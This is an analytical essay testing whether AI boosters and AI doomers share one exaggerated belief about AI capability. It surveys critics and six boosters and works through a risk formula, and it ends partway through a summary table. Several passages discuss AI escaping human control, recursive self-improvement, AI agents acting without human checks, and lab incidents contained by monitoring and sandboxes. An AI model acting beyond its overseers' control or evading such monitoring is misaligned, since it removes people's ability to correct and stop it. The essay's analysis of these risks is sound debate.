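# Do AI Boosters and AI Doomers Share the Same Beliefs About What AI Can Do?

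## The claim that boosters and doomers make the same mistake

People have argued widely about artificial intelligence (AI) since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and much of the argument has come from two camps. Boosters promise very large benefits from AI and want companies to build it quickly. Doomers see a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction or that people will permanently lose control of it. "Doomer" is their opponents' word, often a hostile one, but it is now in common use.

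The shared-error thesis holds that boosters and doomers are both wrong to believe that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful. Its proponents are mostly scholars of AI's social effects and writers on the political left. They consider it misleading to place the two camps at opposite ends of a scale, as news coverage tends to do.

If boosters and doomers do make the same mistake, a legislator can use one argument to set aside both the promise of abundance and the warning of extinction, and turn to the harms that AI products already cause. If they don't, the claim gives people a reason to dismiss a warning without looking at what the warning depends on.

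### Two sides of one coin

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes the claim most concisely. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, an interview from autumn 2025, she said that doomers and boosters both take AI to be a real thing, imminent and inevitable, but doomers expect it to kill everyone and boosters expect it to solve every problem. She called these "the same position with just a different twist at the end". By mid-2026 she had added that both camps think AI is "going to be super powerful", according to *A Discussion with Alex Hanna, Author of the AI CON* (2026), an attendee's account of a public talk in Toronto.

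Of these four shared beliefs, only "super powerful" is about what AI systems can do. Calling AI "a thing" means that the word refers to one technology. "Imminent" is about timing. "Inevitable" is about what people and governments will choose, since a technology that voters could stop is not inevitable, however well it works. Bender's list doesn't cover whether AI would pursue its own goals, or whether anyone could stop it if it did. Those questions are the obvious places to look for why boosters and doomers predict different outcomes.

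Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), begin *The AI Con* (2025) by objecting to the term "AI". They call it "a marketing term" and sort what vendors sell under it into five kinds of automation: making decisions such as setting bail, classifying images, recommending products or posts, converting speech or text from one form to another, and generating text and pictures. They argue that selling all of this under one name lets a chatbot's fluency make a program that decides who gets social benefits seem intelligent. The systems have changed a great deal since they were writing in late 2024, but those changes don't affect their objection to the term.

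Bender and Hanna's book introduces doomers through a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the forum by asking his guests for their p(doom), the probability each gave to an AI catastrophe. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna say such numbers are based on fantasy, not data, and they call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the companies' products while actual harms go unnoticed. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because a face-recognition search had matched his driver's licence to footage of a theft by someone else.

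The extinction story and the sales pitch both depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, Bender and Hanna write that doomerism is "predicated on" the development of AGI, which they regard as poorly defined. Boosters at the large companies promise AGI too. So if AGI is a fiction, neither the threat doomers fear nor the product boosters promise is real.

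In June 2023 Émile Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traced boosters and doomers to "common origins" in a bundle of futurist ideologies. Torres, a philosopher and former insider, and Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, named the bundle TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres later argued in the journal *First Monday* that the moral outlook behind the drive for AGI descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and they urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they are interested in how AGI became a dominant goal of the field.

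Torres compares the camps most closely in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published by Truthdig in late 2023. Effective accelerationists want AGI as fast as possible. Longtermists believe that most of the people who could ever live would live in the far future, so surviving until then matters more than almost anything. Torres calls their quarrel a family dispute. Both movements want civilisation to grow and spread into space, and both expect AGI to make this possible. Neither insists that the beings who settle space be biological. On a map of ideologies five feet square, Torres would put accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart and AI ethics three feet from both.

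The same essay contains the best evidence that the two movements disagree about danger. Torres says their most significant difference is over the existential risk from AGI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, gives this catastrophe a "zero or near zero probability". Longtermists, as Torres describes them, think that an AGI with the wrong values would kill everyone by default. The movements also differ on the remedy. Accelerationists would release many AGIs and let the good ones check the bad, while the prominent doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for a ban. Someone who campaigns for a ban does not think AI is inevitable, so that item on Bender's list does not apply to him. Torres has shown that two groups can want the same future and expect the same machine, yet disagree almost completely about whether AGI will kill them.

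By the end of 2025, some critics had shifted their focus from what boosters and doomers believe to questions of power. James O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task) owes very little to scientific consensus. He cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who speaks of a risk to human existence while racing to build AGI, and Elon Musk, who warns of apocalypse while founding AI companies. O'Sullivan calls this "politics masked as predictions". He argues that the warnings cast the people building AI as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires a great deal of capital and very little regulation.

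### The warning of September 2026

The thesis reached its largest audience in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He had been there for four months, and at OpenAI before that. He wrote that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), backed Coxon up but stayed in his job. He put his own probability of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

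Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published that week, counted 142 million views on X. By Wednesday afternoon, politicians of both parties had responded. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

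The science writer Philip Ball observed in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that none of this was new. He lists a dozen years of similar warnings, starting with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. He was dismayed that journalists asked so little about the source of the warnings and assumed that people who make a technology must know best. He had already argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (September 2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In the October essay he says that the industry set the terms of the debate, that its leaders now seem to believe their own myth of genius, and that the line between boosters and doomers is less clear than it looks. He writes that the real objection is to the framing, not the probabilities. That position makes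 it awkward to defend the claim that boosters and doomers make the same mistake, because whether a belief is exaggerated is a question about probabilities.

Richard Seymour replied to Coxon and Hubinger within days in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He calls the malevolent superintelligence the "dark obverse" of the singularity, the moment when AI that surpasses people in nearly every field starts to improve itself faster than they can follow. So far his argument is the same as Bender's, that boosters and doomers are describing the same imaginary machine.

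Much of Seymour's argument, however, is against a belief that boosters need not hold. He argues that a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no more goals than a thermostat has. Doomers notice a regular pattern in the model's output and call it a goal, which is harmless shorthand, but they then treat that goal as a cause that could generate further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. A booster who promises abundance from obedient software does not make this mistake. So on Seymour's own account, boosters share at most one of the doomers' two errors.

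Writers on the left did not all agree. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) argued in *The Nation* that recent reports of AI's destructive power warranted fear and aggressive regulation. Blix and Glimmer are critics of the industry, but in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* they worry that calling AI hype, or calling doomerism advertising, "falls woefully short" as an account of what is happening.

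### The argument in four premises

With the rhetoric removed, the thesis comes to this:

1. Boosters hold a belief, B, about what AI can or will do.
2. Doomers hold B too.
3. Each side's conclusion depends on B.
4. B is exaggerated.

If all four are true, both camps base their case on the same exaggeration. The argument is valid as long as B means the same thing throughout, but keeping its meaning fixed is harder than it sounds.

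Suppose B is "AI will soon do most mental work better than people". Doomers generally accept that, as do many boosters, and both the utopia and the catastrophe seem to require something like it. Now suppose B is "AI will act on its own and nobody will be able to control it". Doomers think this is likely enough to fear, and Seymour's thermostat example is directed against it. But the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, promise enormous benefits while describing AI as software under human direction, so premise 1 looks false of them. A critic who uses the milder belief to show that the camps agree, and the stronger one to show that they exaggerate, has not shown that the two camps share an error.

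Premise 3 also needs care. If a conclusion depends on B, it fails when B is false, but B alone may not be enough to establish it. Doomers also need claims about what the AI would pursue and whether people could stop it, while boosters need the claim that control holds and the benefits arrive. The thesis appeals to critics because, if both conclusions depend on B, they can refute both camps by refuting that one belief. But the boosters' conclusion may not depend on B, since very large benefits might come from systems that do a few valuable things well and never approach general intelligence.

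Proponents often assert premise 4 more than they argue for it. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) describes Hubinger's mechanism for extinction as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, and says flatly that there is no evidence of it. Checking that claim requires recent measurements, and reasoning about the two camps can't settle it.

All of this concerns the strong version of the thesis, that boosters and doomers hold the same exaggerated belief. In a weaker version, both exaggerate, but perhaps about different things. Boosters might overestimate how much good AI will do, or how easily people will control it, while doomers overestimate its independence. Andreessen and Huang are not counterexamples to the weaker version. But it is much less useful to a critic, who would have to refute the two exaggerations separately and might succeed with only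 one.

Bender's "same position" is the strong version of the claim. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, an early-2023 piece with a very similar slogan, is closer to the weak one. It grants that AI has far more substance than the previous year's craze for digital collectibles, and calls a chatbot that wrote usable code from a plain-English request "pretty astonishing." It argues that both the hype and the panic have drifted from reality, and that the same people often spread both. Musk and the later-convicted financier Sam Bankman-Fried, for example, had both promoted fears of an AI apocalypse.

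### Motive, money and attention

Much of the literature is about why people make claims about AI, which is a separate question from whether those claims are mistaken. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) argues that hype is a structural part of an American economy in which venture capital dominates technology. *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) argues that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's need for investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning of extinction can also be an advertisement for extraordinary power. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objects to a "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption" that draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Hanna told KQED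 that boosters and doomers are often the same people, or move in the same circles.

All of these claims could be true even if boosters and doomers don't make the same mistake. An insurance company profits when homeowners fear fire, but you can't tell from its profits how often houses burn. Two people could also make the same mistake with no money at stake and no acquaintances in common.

If Hubinger's word were the only reason to believe his 10 per cent, it would be fair to discount it because his employer has an interest in looking powerful. But the marketing explanation fits the events of September rather badly. Coxon gave up his job to accuse his employer of recklessness. According to Axios, the AI companies were in a panic about public dislike of their products even before he spoke, and they most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI ahead of the election. Senators responded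 by talking of death machines, which would not help a company sell AI. Axios reports that critics hear "fear-based marketing" when a company warns of catastrophe and spends hundreds of billions to speed up. They are right that this is inconsistent, but the company's conduct doesn't show how large the danger is.

The more careful proponents do not rely on accusations of bad faith. Seymour says he has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Bender and Hanna allow that people who sell AI sometimes believe their own marketing. Anyone can also accuse anyone else of selling something. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for *Fortune*, the booster Stephen Messer (2026) writes that everyone who tells the extinction story is selling something, and that what is actually on its way is "the most magical age in human history". He makes the critics' accusation against doomers but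 not against boosters.

### What "powerful" runs together

Much of the confusion sits in the word "powerful", which covers at least four matters that can vary separately.

Capability is which tasks an AI system can perform and how well. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps and adjusts its actions to reach them. This definition refers only to behaviour, so someone who agrees with Seymour that software has no inner goals can still use it. Controllability is whether people can direct, correct and stop a system, even one more capable than they are. Timing is when a given capability arrives, not how fast things change once it is near.

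A machine can be superhuman at its task without being any danger to the person using it. A chess engine, for example, is far more capable at chess than any human champion but can do nothing else. It has a narrow sort of agency within a game, since it looks many moves ahead and changes course when the opponent replies. It is also about as controllable as a machine can be, because anyone can close the program and no move on the board affects whether they do.

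A chatbot has much broader capability than the chess engine. It can discuss a contract, a rash and a software bug within the same minute. Its agency is low, because it answers and then waits for the next message. Control is more mixed than for the chess engine, which shows that directing a system and stopping it are different abilities. New Lines Magazine recalls Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that soon began producing racist abuse. Microsoft had failed to direct Tay, but could easily stop it by taking it offline.

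Suppose someone gives the model behind a chatbot a computer, some passwords and an assignment that takes several days, such as rewriting a large program in another language. The model makes a plan, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries another route when one fails. Its capability may have hardly changed, in that it may know no more than the chatbot did and answer any single question no better. But its agency is far higher, and control has become a practical problem. The risk depends heavily on whether anyone checks the work between steps, what the passwords give the system access to, and how it behaves when told to stop halfway through a task.

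Timing is a separate question for all three systems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the year is no evidence about whether chess engines are controllable. Similarly, two people can agree that AI will one day run a company unaided but disagree by thirty years about when. They can also agree on the year but disagree about whether superintelligence would follow within months or only after decades.

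### A worked example

Arithmetic makes the difference between these properties easier to see. One route to catastrophe has four steps, and the chance of the whole is the product of the chances of each, provided that each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened:

Risk = P(capability) × P(goal-directed, given capability) × P(control fails, given both) × P(no recovery)

P(capability) is the chance that AI outperforms people at most mental work within some fixed period, such as this century. The second factor is the chance that such AI pursues goals over long stretches of time, a strong form of agency. The third is the chance that people fail to direct, correct or stop it, and the fourth is the chance that they never regain control. The formula leaves out other routes, such as a person using an obedient AI to make a weapon.

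Here are three imaginary people. Every figure is illustrative and belongs to no actual booster, doomer or sceptic.

| | Capability | Goal-directed | Control fails | No recovery | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Booster | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04% |
| Capability sceptic | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.9% |

The doomer and the booster agree exactly about capability, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 750. All of that difference comes from the other three columns, where they differ by factors of 18 on goals, 12 on control and 3.5 on recovery. Bender could fairly say that these two share a belief about how powerful AI will be, but not that there is little daylight between them.

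The sceptic thinks the booster and the doomer have both believed the hype, yet her estimate of the risk is still nearly fifty times the booster's 0.04 per cent. To match the booster's figure by doubting capability alone, she would have to put the chance of such AI at about one in a thousand. Whether two people agree about capability therefore does not determine whether they agree about risk.

The shared-error thesis is partly right. The risk on this route cannot exceed the figure in the first column, so a critic who could show that this figure is nearly zero would refute the doomer. That would also reduce the booster's promise in the same proportion, wherever the promise depends on AI that outdoes people. No other column affects both camps this way. If Seymour is right and the second figure is close to zero, the doomer's case fails however capable AI becomes, but the booster can still promise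 abundance.

The risk depends on the period it covers. Someone who accepts the doomer's last three figures, but gives the capability only a 0.1 chance of arriving within ten years, puts the risk at about 4 per cent for the decade and may still put it at 30 per cent for the century. Hubinger's figure was for a decade. On the doomer's last three figures, the capability needs a roughly 26 per cent chance of arriving in that time for the risk to reach 10 per cent. On the booster's, the risk would be only 0.05 per cent even if such AI were certain to arrive within ten years.

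## What boosters who call AI a tool say it can do

Premise 1 of the shared-error thesis is about real boosters, who might not give capability anything like the 0.8 that the imaginary booster in that example does. The best test of the premise is boosters who promise enormous benefits while calling AI a tool, or just software, because they are the most likely exceptions. Six of them have said enough in public to examine: Andreessen; Huang; David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI; Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z; and two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. Two of the six say that AGI already exists, and two others have called it overhyped. Several have changed their positions since they first spoke, so the dates of their statements matter.

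### Andreessen, from tutors to AGI

In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, Andreessen wrote that AI would "make everything we care about better" (quoted in Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*). He called it "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created". He expected it to bring new medicines, help against climate change, progress in space exploration and a golden age for the arts. He also expected every child to have a tutor that was "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful" (quoted in Prakash, 2023).

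These promises require very different amounts of capability. A patient tutor has to be right about school subjects and never get tired. New medicines might come from narrow programs that only predict how molecules behave. "Infinitely knowledgeable" is probably more fairly read as salesmanship than as a forecast, though it does describe something beyond any human teacher. None of the promises includes the claim that AI will match people at most mental work, and few of them require it to.

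Andreessen described AI as a program that takes in data and produces output, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", as quoted by NAB Amplify. He thinks software cannot want anything, so he does not expect it to turn on its owners. But of the five common fears about AI he discussed, he accepted only that it would make crime, including cybercrime, easier. So even in 2023 he thought the tool was powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands. His answer was to use AI for defence as well.

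Three years later he claimed much more. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he said of AGI, "We crossed that about 3 months ago" (Hale, 2026). His firm posted the episode on 20 May 2026, so he was dating AGI to about February. If he meant AGI in the usual sense, he was claiming as much about present AI capability as most doomers do.

In a16z's summary of the episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), Andreessen still presents AI as "cognitive augmentation" more than as a replacement for people. In his account, one person gets abilities that used to take a team of experts. He did not describe AI as anything like an independent actor, so his view combines high capability with low agency, much like the booster's row in the worked example.

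Andreessen is also more cautious about speed than his remark to Rogan suggests. The podcast Latent Space released an interview with him on 3 April 2026, some weeks after the date he later gave for AGI's arrival. Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* (2026) describes AI as an "80-year overnight success" and puts recursive self-improvement at the end of a line of advances that begins with early neural networks. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he also argued that "both AI utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change", because eight billion people are messy and slow to adapt.

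Andreessen, himself a booster, agrees with Bender that boosters and doomers share a mistake, but he thinks the mistake is about how fast society will change. Bender would presumably count him among the people making the mistake she describes. His argument doesn't require AI to be weak. On his account, AGI could arrive in February and most people's lives could still be much the same in April.

### Huang and the omelette

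Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but he used the term for AI that outperforms people in narrow fields. At the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast, one of the hosts asked him whether the AGI moment had come. He thought it had, according to the Chinese transcript published by 龙 in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which he needs only to drive, not to make him an omelette. He considers it superintelligent within that narrow field because it has a tenth as many accidents as people do. He said the same of protein synthesis and of virtual screening, in which software picks out promising drug molecules before anyone makes them.

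By that standard, Deep Blue would count as a superintelligence in 1997. A car that drives far more safely than people and does nothing else is close to the opposite of *general* intelligence, so Huang's "yes" is poor evidence that he thinks AI can do most mental work. In the same interview he listed predictions of mass job losses and said they had all failed, which would be odd to stress if he thought machines could already replace most office workers.

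Huang similarly described recursive self-improvement as a collection of sensible techniques. Models learn from examples in a prompt, build up skills, review their own work, improve through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and generate data for further training. Engineers can then use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on without changing the base model. Later they retrain the base model on what the system has learned. Huang complained that some people had weaponized the term to suggest that the technology would get out of control. He said a company can do all this internally, but before releasing a product it has to evaluate and test it and make sure that nothing has got worse.

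This safeguard comes at release, so it should catch a faulty product but might miss a system that did harm while still inside the company, where the self-improving would take place. Huang himself told the audience that every actual problem so far had come from the leading labs, because only they have enough computing power. He mentioned four incidents at one lab and a major one at another. He was willing to bet that each lab could find the cause and prevent a repeat with better monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running AI systems).

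He also said he would worry if a lab investigated an incident and concluded that it did not know what had happened and could not control its system. In that case, he said, outside engineers should go in and help. He thought such a finding unlikely, but naming it makes his confidence a prediction about engineering that future incidents could count against.

A few days later he was much more definite. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that he told CBS there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. He called concerns about safety legitimate and said the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He wanted companies to put engineers to work on safety and governments to apply existing law before writing new rules for AI.

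Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, objected that zero is a strong number and that Huang had recently taken a softer position, saying that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Huang said this at the summit, in the same week as the CBS excerpt, not in August as the headline says. The two statements are consistent if Huang believes that a company could lose control of its own development work without endangering the world, but they give very different impressions of how safe he thinks AI is.

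Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about AI, gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse. When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Huang about this estimate on 23 September, Huang replied, "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Scribner points out that Hinton had himself called such figures a "wild guess". But the same objection applies to Huang's estimate of zero, because evidence too weak to support a 10 per cent chance can't rule one out either.

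His estimate of zero covers only about four years, so someone could accept it and still worry about 2040. It also leaves open which step towards catastrophe he thinks cannot happen by 2030. He would be a capability sceptic if he expects AI to stay narrow, but not if he expects it to become very capable while people stay firmly in charge.

### Trump's "hoax"

Trump telephoned during Huang's session, and the organisers played the call over the hall's loudspeakers. He called the whole thing a hoax. According to 龙, he said that neither robots nor AI would take over the world. He also called data centres the oil of the next 20 or 25 years, and far bigger than the internet. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, called it a staged call-in and thought it made people more worried. Reports conflict on whether Huang accepted the word "hoax". Dina says he did not, but 龙 says that after the call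 he praised Trump for seeing through the hoax when polls were against him.

Trump was calling the AI takeover a hoax, and plainly did not mean that AI does not work. In a Truth Social post the same month, quoted by Hong, he refused to stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet itself". Bender also thinks no takeover is coming, but her reason is that AI is much less capable than its makers say, while Trump expects it to transform the economy.

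### Sacks against the rapid takeoff

Sacks made the most detailed case for modest expectations in a post on X in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-5. The economics blog Marginal Revolution endorsed the post and reprinted it in full in *David Sacks is correct*. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", Sacks wrote. He was rejecting the prediction that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence.

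Sacks made three observations against this story. The leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores. Their makers kept overtaking each other, which he said should not be possible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. And the models were specialising, for example in coding or mathematics, whereas in the story one model would know everything.

The leapfrogging argument is sound. The labs were overtaking each other, which they could not have done if one had taken off, so none had by August 2025, though it does not follow that none will. The clustering argument is weaker because it concerns the gaps between labs, whereas a takeoff concerns how capable their models become. Suppose five labs each double the ability of their best model every six months and never get more than 10 per cent apart. They would cluster and leapfrog throughout, and after two years all five would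 have models sixteen times better. Specialisation does not rule out a takeoff either, since a model can be especially good at coding while it improves at everything else.

Competition is relevant to the fear that one machine will outgrow everyone. Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" and no single dominant AGI. Sacks added that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. Several near-equal rivals and cheap open models are reassuring to someone with that fear, but less so to someone who thinks every lab is building something it cannot control.

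Sacks also said that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives, and that people had to supply context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process many times to get anything of business value. He borrowed Srinivasan's phrase that AI works "middle-to-middle", with a person at each end, and concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, cited contrary evidence that layoffs had jumped 140 per cent that July, with nearly half of them linked to AI and "technological updates".

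Sacks's zero refers to AI's ability to choose a goal, which is different from the ability to pursue one. A system that gets its goal from a person can still work towards it for days, which is all the worked example requires for agency. His remarks about constant prompting and checking do count against agency, but he was describing the models of summer 2025.

He acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that nothing guaranteed that competition would last. The dystopia he considered most likely was a merger of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship. He was worried about who would control AI, and assumed that someone could. The blogger at Marginal Revolution agreed with him, and added that GPT-5, though impressive, was evidence against extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian". They belong to a third group of people, who like the product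 and think both extremes are wrong.

By September 2026 Sacks was telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic", and saying that developers had to make their own technology safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). At the end of October he criticized Anthropic. According to a Chinese account, *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明* (历史的进城, 2026), he said the company was pushing recursive self-improvement very fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for control over the pace of AI in a public letter, which Sacks described as an alibi prepared in case self-improvement ran out of control. He said Anthropic must have known that the world would never agree to slow down, so the letter was virtue signalling. He predicted that the company and the doomers would eventually split.

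In 2025 Sacks treated AI self-improvement as part of a story that had failed to come true, but in October 2026 he described it as something a leading company was working on. He did not say the effort would succeed, and he attributed the worry about losing control to Anthropic without endorsing it. But he can no longer say the doomers were wrong to expect companies to attempt AI self-improvement.

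### Acharya's loops

Acharya credits AI with more independence than Sacks did, but like Sacks he does not expect a fast takeoff. His interview appeared in 凤凰网's *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (2026) on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that the most experienced people at the leading labs do not see recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. They see an "autocatalytic" effect, in which a lab uses its technology to improve its own processes. He doubts a fast takeoff because the argument for one always seems to rely on something nobody can describe suddenly happening.

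Acharya may have conceded more than he intended with the chemical comparison. An autocatalytic reaction makes a substance that speeds up the same reaction, so it starts slowly, accelerates, and levels off as the ingredients run out. Like recursive self-improvement, this is a feedback loop. Acharya and the doomers therefore agree that AI helps to build AI, but they disagree about how much each round adds to the next and what eventually stops the process.

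He names two things that slow AI's effects. First, the economy absorbs new technology slowly. He thinks models are improving faster than ever, but when he went back to the small town where he grew up, he found life there not much changed. Second, few problems are really limited by intelligence. He says that neither FedEx nor Domino's Pizza would grow exponentially if it were given a data centre full of PhDs. Both points seem right for businesses like these. They are weaker for AI research, which is arguably one of the activities where extra intelligence would help most, even if it also needs chips and electricity.

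Acharya plays down the runaway, but he makes strong claims about what AI can already do. He describes companies as sets of "loops". In one, a customer reports a bug, and the system reproduces it, writes a fix and reviews the fix. If the change is risky, a person approves it. Otherwise the system releases it and emails the customer. The whole process can take about five minutes. He expects similar loops in marketing, sales and legal work, nested inside larger ones that eventually tell the chief executive to change strategy. No person checks a low-risk fix in Acharya's bug-fixing loop, whereas Sacks had said thirteen months earlier that people must check AI's output before it is worth anything.

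However, he thinks AI can work toward a goal but cannot decide which goal to pursue next. He says models are still poor at original thinking about situations unlike their training data, and he doubts that their recent originality in mathematics will carry over to business. So he leaves sales, strategy and exceptional cases to people. This is a claim about present limits, and he gives no reason why models could never learn to choose goals.

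### LeCun and Ng on the limits of today's models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to found a company. He has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and understand the physical world poorly. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" proposes a different design built around a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can plan. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the models of the time were not as smart as a house cat and that talk of an existential threat was nonsense.

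One of his arguments is that long answers from a language model should nearly always fail. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error the model cannot recover from. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and under 1 per cent after 5,000.

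LeCun's arithmetic is right, but he assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Acharya's bug-fixing system tests its work and tries again when something fails, so it can recover from many of its mistakes. LeCun made his argument in lectures from 2023, when most chatbots simply wrote an answer from beginning to end, and it applies much better to them than to an agent that runs tests.

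Despite his remark about the house cat, LeCun has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. He expects this to happen gradually, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that it would not be an event. He thinks engineers can keep such machines safe by building in objectives and guardrails that the machines must satisfy. So he expects something very like superintelligence, but does not think that current methods will lead to it or that it would escape control.

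Ng co-founded Google's deep learning team, Google Brain, and the online education company Coursera. He has called AI "the new electricity", which is clearly a booster's claim, but in 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In July 2025 he told an audience of start-up founders that AGI was overhyped and that for a long time there would be many things people could do and AI could not. Bender would agree that AGI is overhyped, but Ng was telling the founders to build products with AI.

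In January 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that AGI had become a term of hype without a precise meaning, and he proposed a test to give it one. A judge sets a multi-day work assignment for either an AI system or a skilled professional, using a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The system passes if it does the work as well as the professional. The test is hard to pass, partly because the judge chooses the job, so the system cannot prepare for a known list of tasks.

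### One word, several thresholds

Boosters would probably disagree about how to classify a system that could rewrite a large program over several days as well as a professional team, but was unreliable at running a business and could not drive a car. Huang could call it superintelligent within its field. It would fail Ng's test if the judge asked for something outside programming. LeCun would want to know whether it understood the physical world, and he dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. In 2025, Sacks associated AGI with a scenario in which one model pulls far ahead of the rest, so the system would not impress him if it had four close rivals. Andreessen thinks the models of early 2026 had already qualified as AGI, which suggests a lower standard than Ng's.

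So Huang can say that AGI is here and Sacks can call it overhyped without disagreeing about what any existing system can do. Huang and Andreessen, who both say AGI has arrived, may disagree about a great deal. A critic who quotes boosters on AGI to show that they believe in an all-powerful machine has to check what each speaker would count as AGI. The meaning of "self-improvement" also varies, since Huang uses it for ordinary engineering and Acharya only for a runaway process.

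The mild version of premise 1 is that AI will soon do most mental work better than people. Andreessen comes closest to believing this, but even he says that AI adds to people's abilities more than it replaces them. LeCun accepts that machines will reach that level but doesn't think language models will get them there. Huang's examples are too narrow to show whether he agrees. Acharya and Ng both describe important work that AI cannot yet do, as Sacks did in 2025. None of the six supports the stronger version, that there will be AI nobody can control. The premise may still be true of boosters who run AI labs, but a critic cannot assume it is true of everyone who promises abundance.

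The table gives each speaker's position, with the date where it matters. A dash means that none of the statements above settles the question.

| Speaker | Present capability | Superintelligence | Self-improvement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | AGI since about February 2026 | – | One of today's breakthroughs (April 2026) | People own and control AI (2023) |
| Huang | AGI is here, with narrow examples (September 2026) | Already here in some narrow fields | Ordinary engineering, with tests before release | An engineering problem; 0% chance the world ends by 2030 |
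| Sacks | Useful, but needs prompting and checking (August 2025) | No sign of it in 2025, though this could change | No runaway in 2025; Anthropic is racing towards it (October 2026) | People set the goals; developers must ensure safety |
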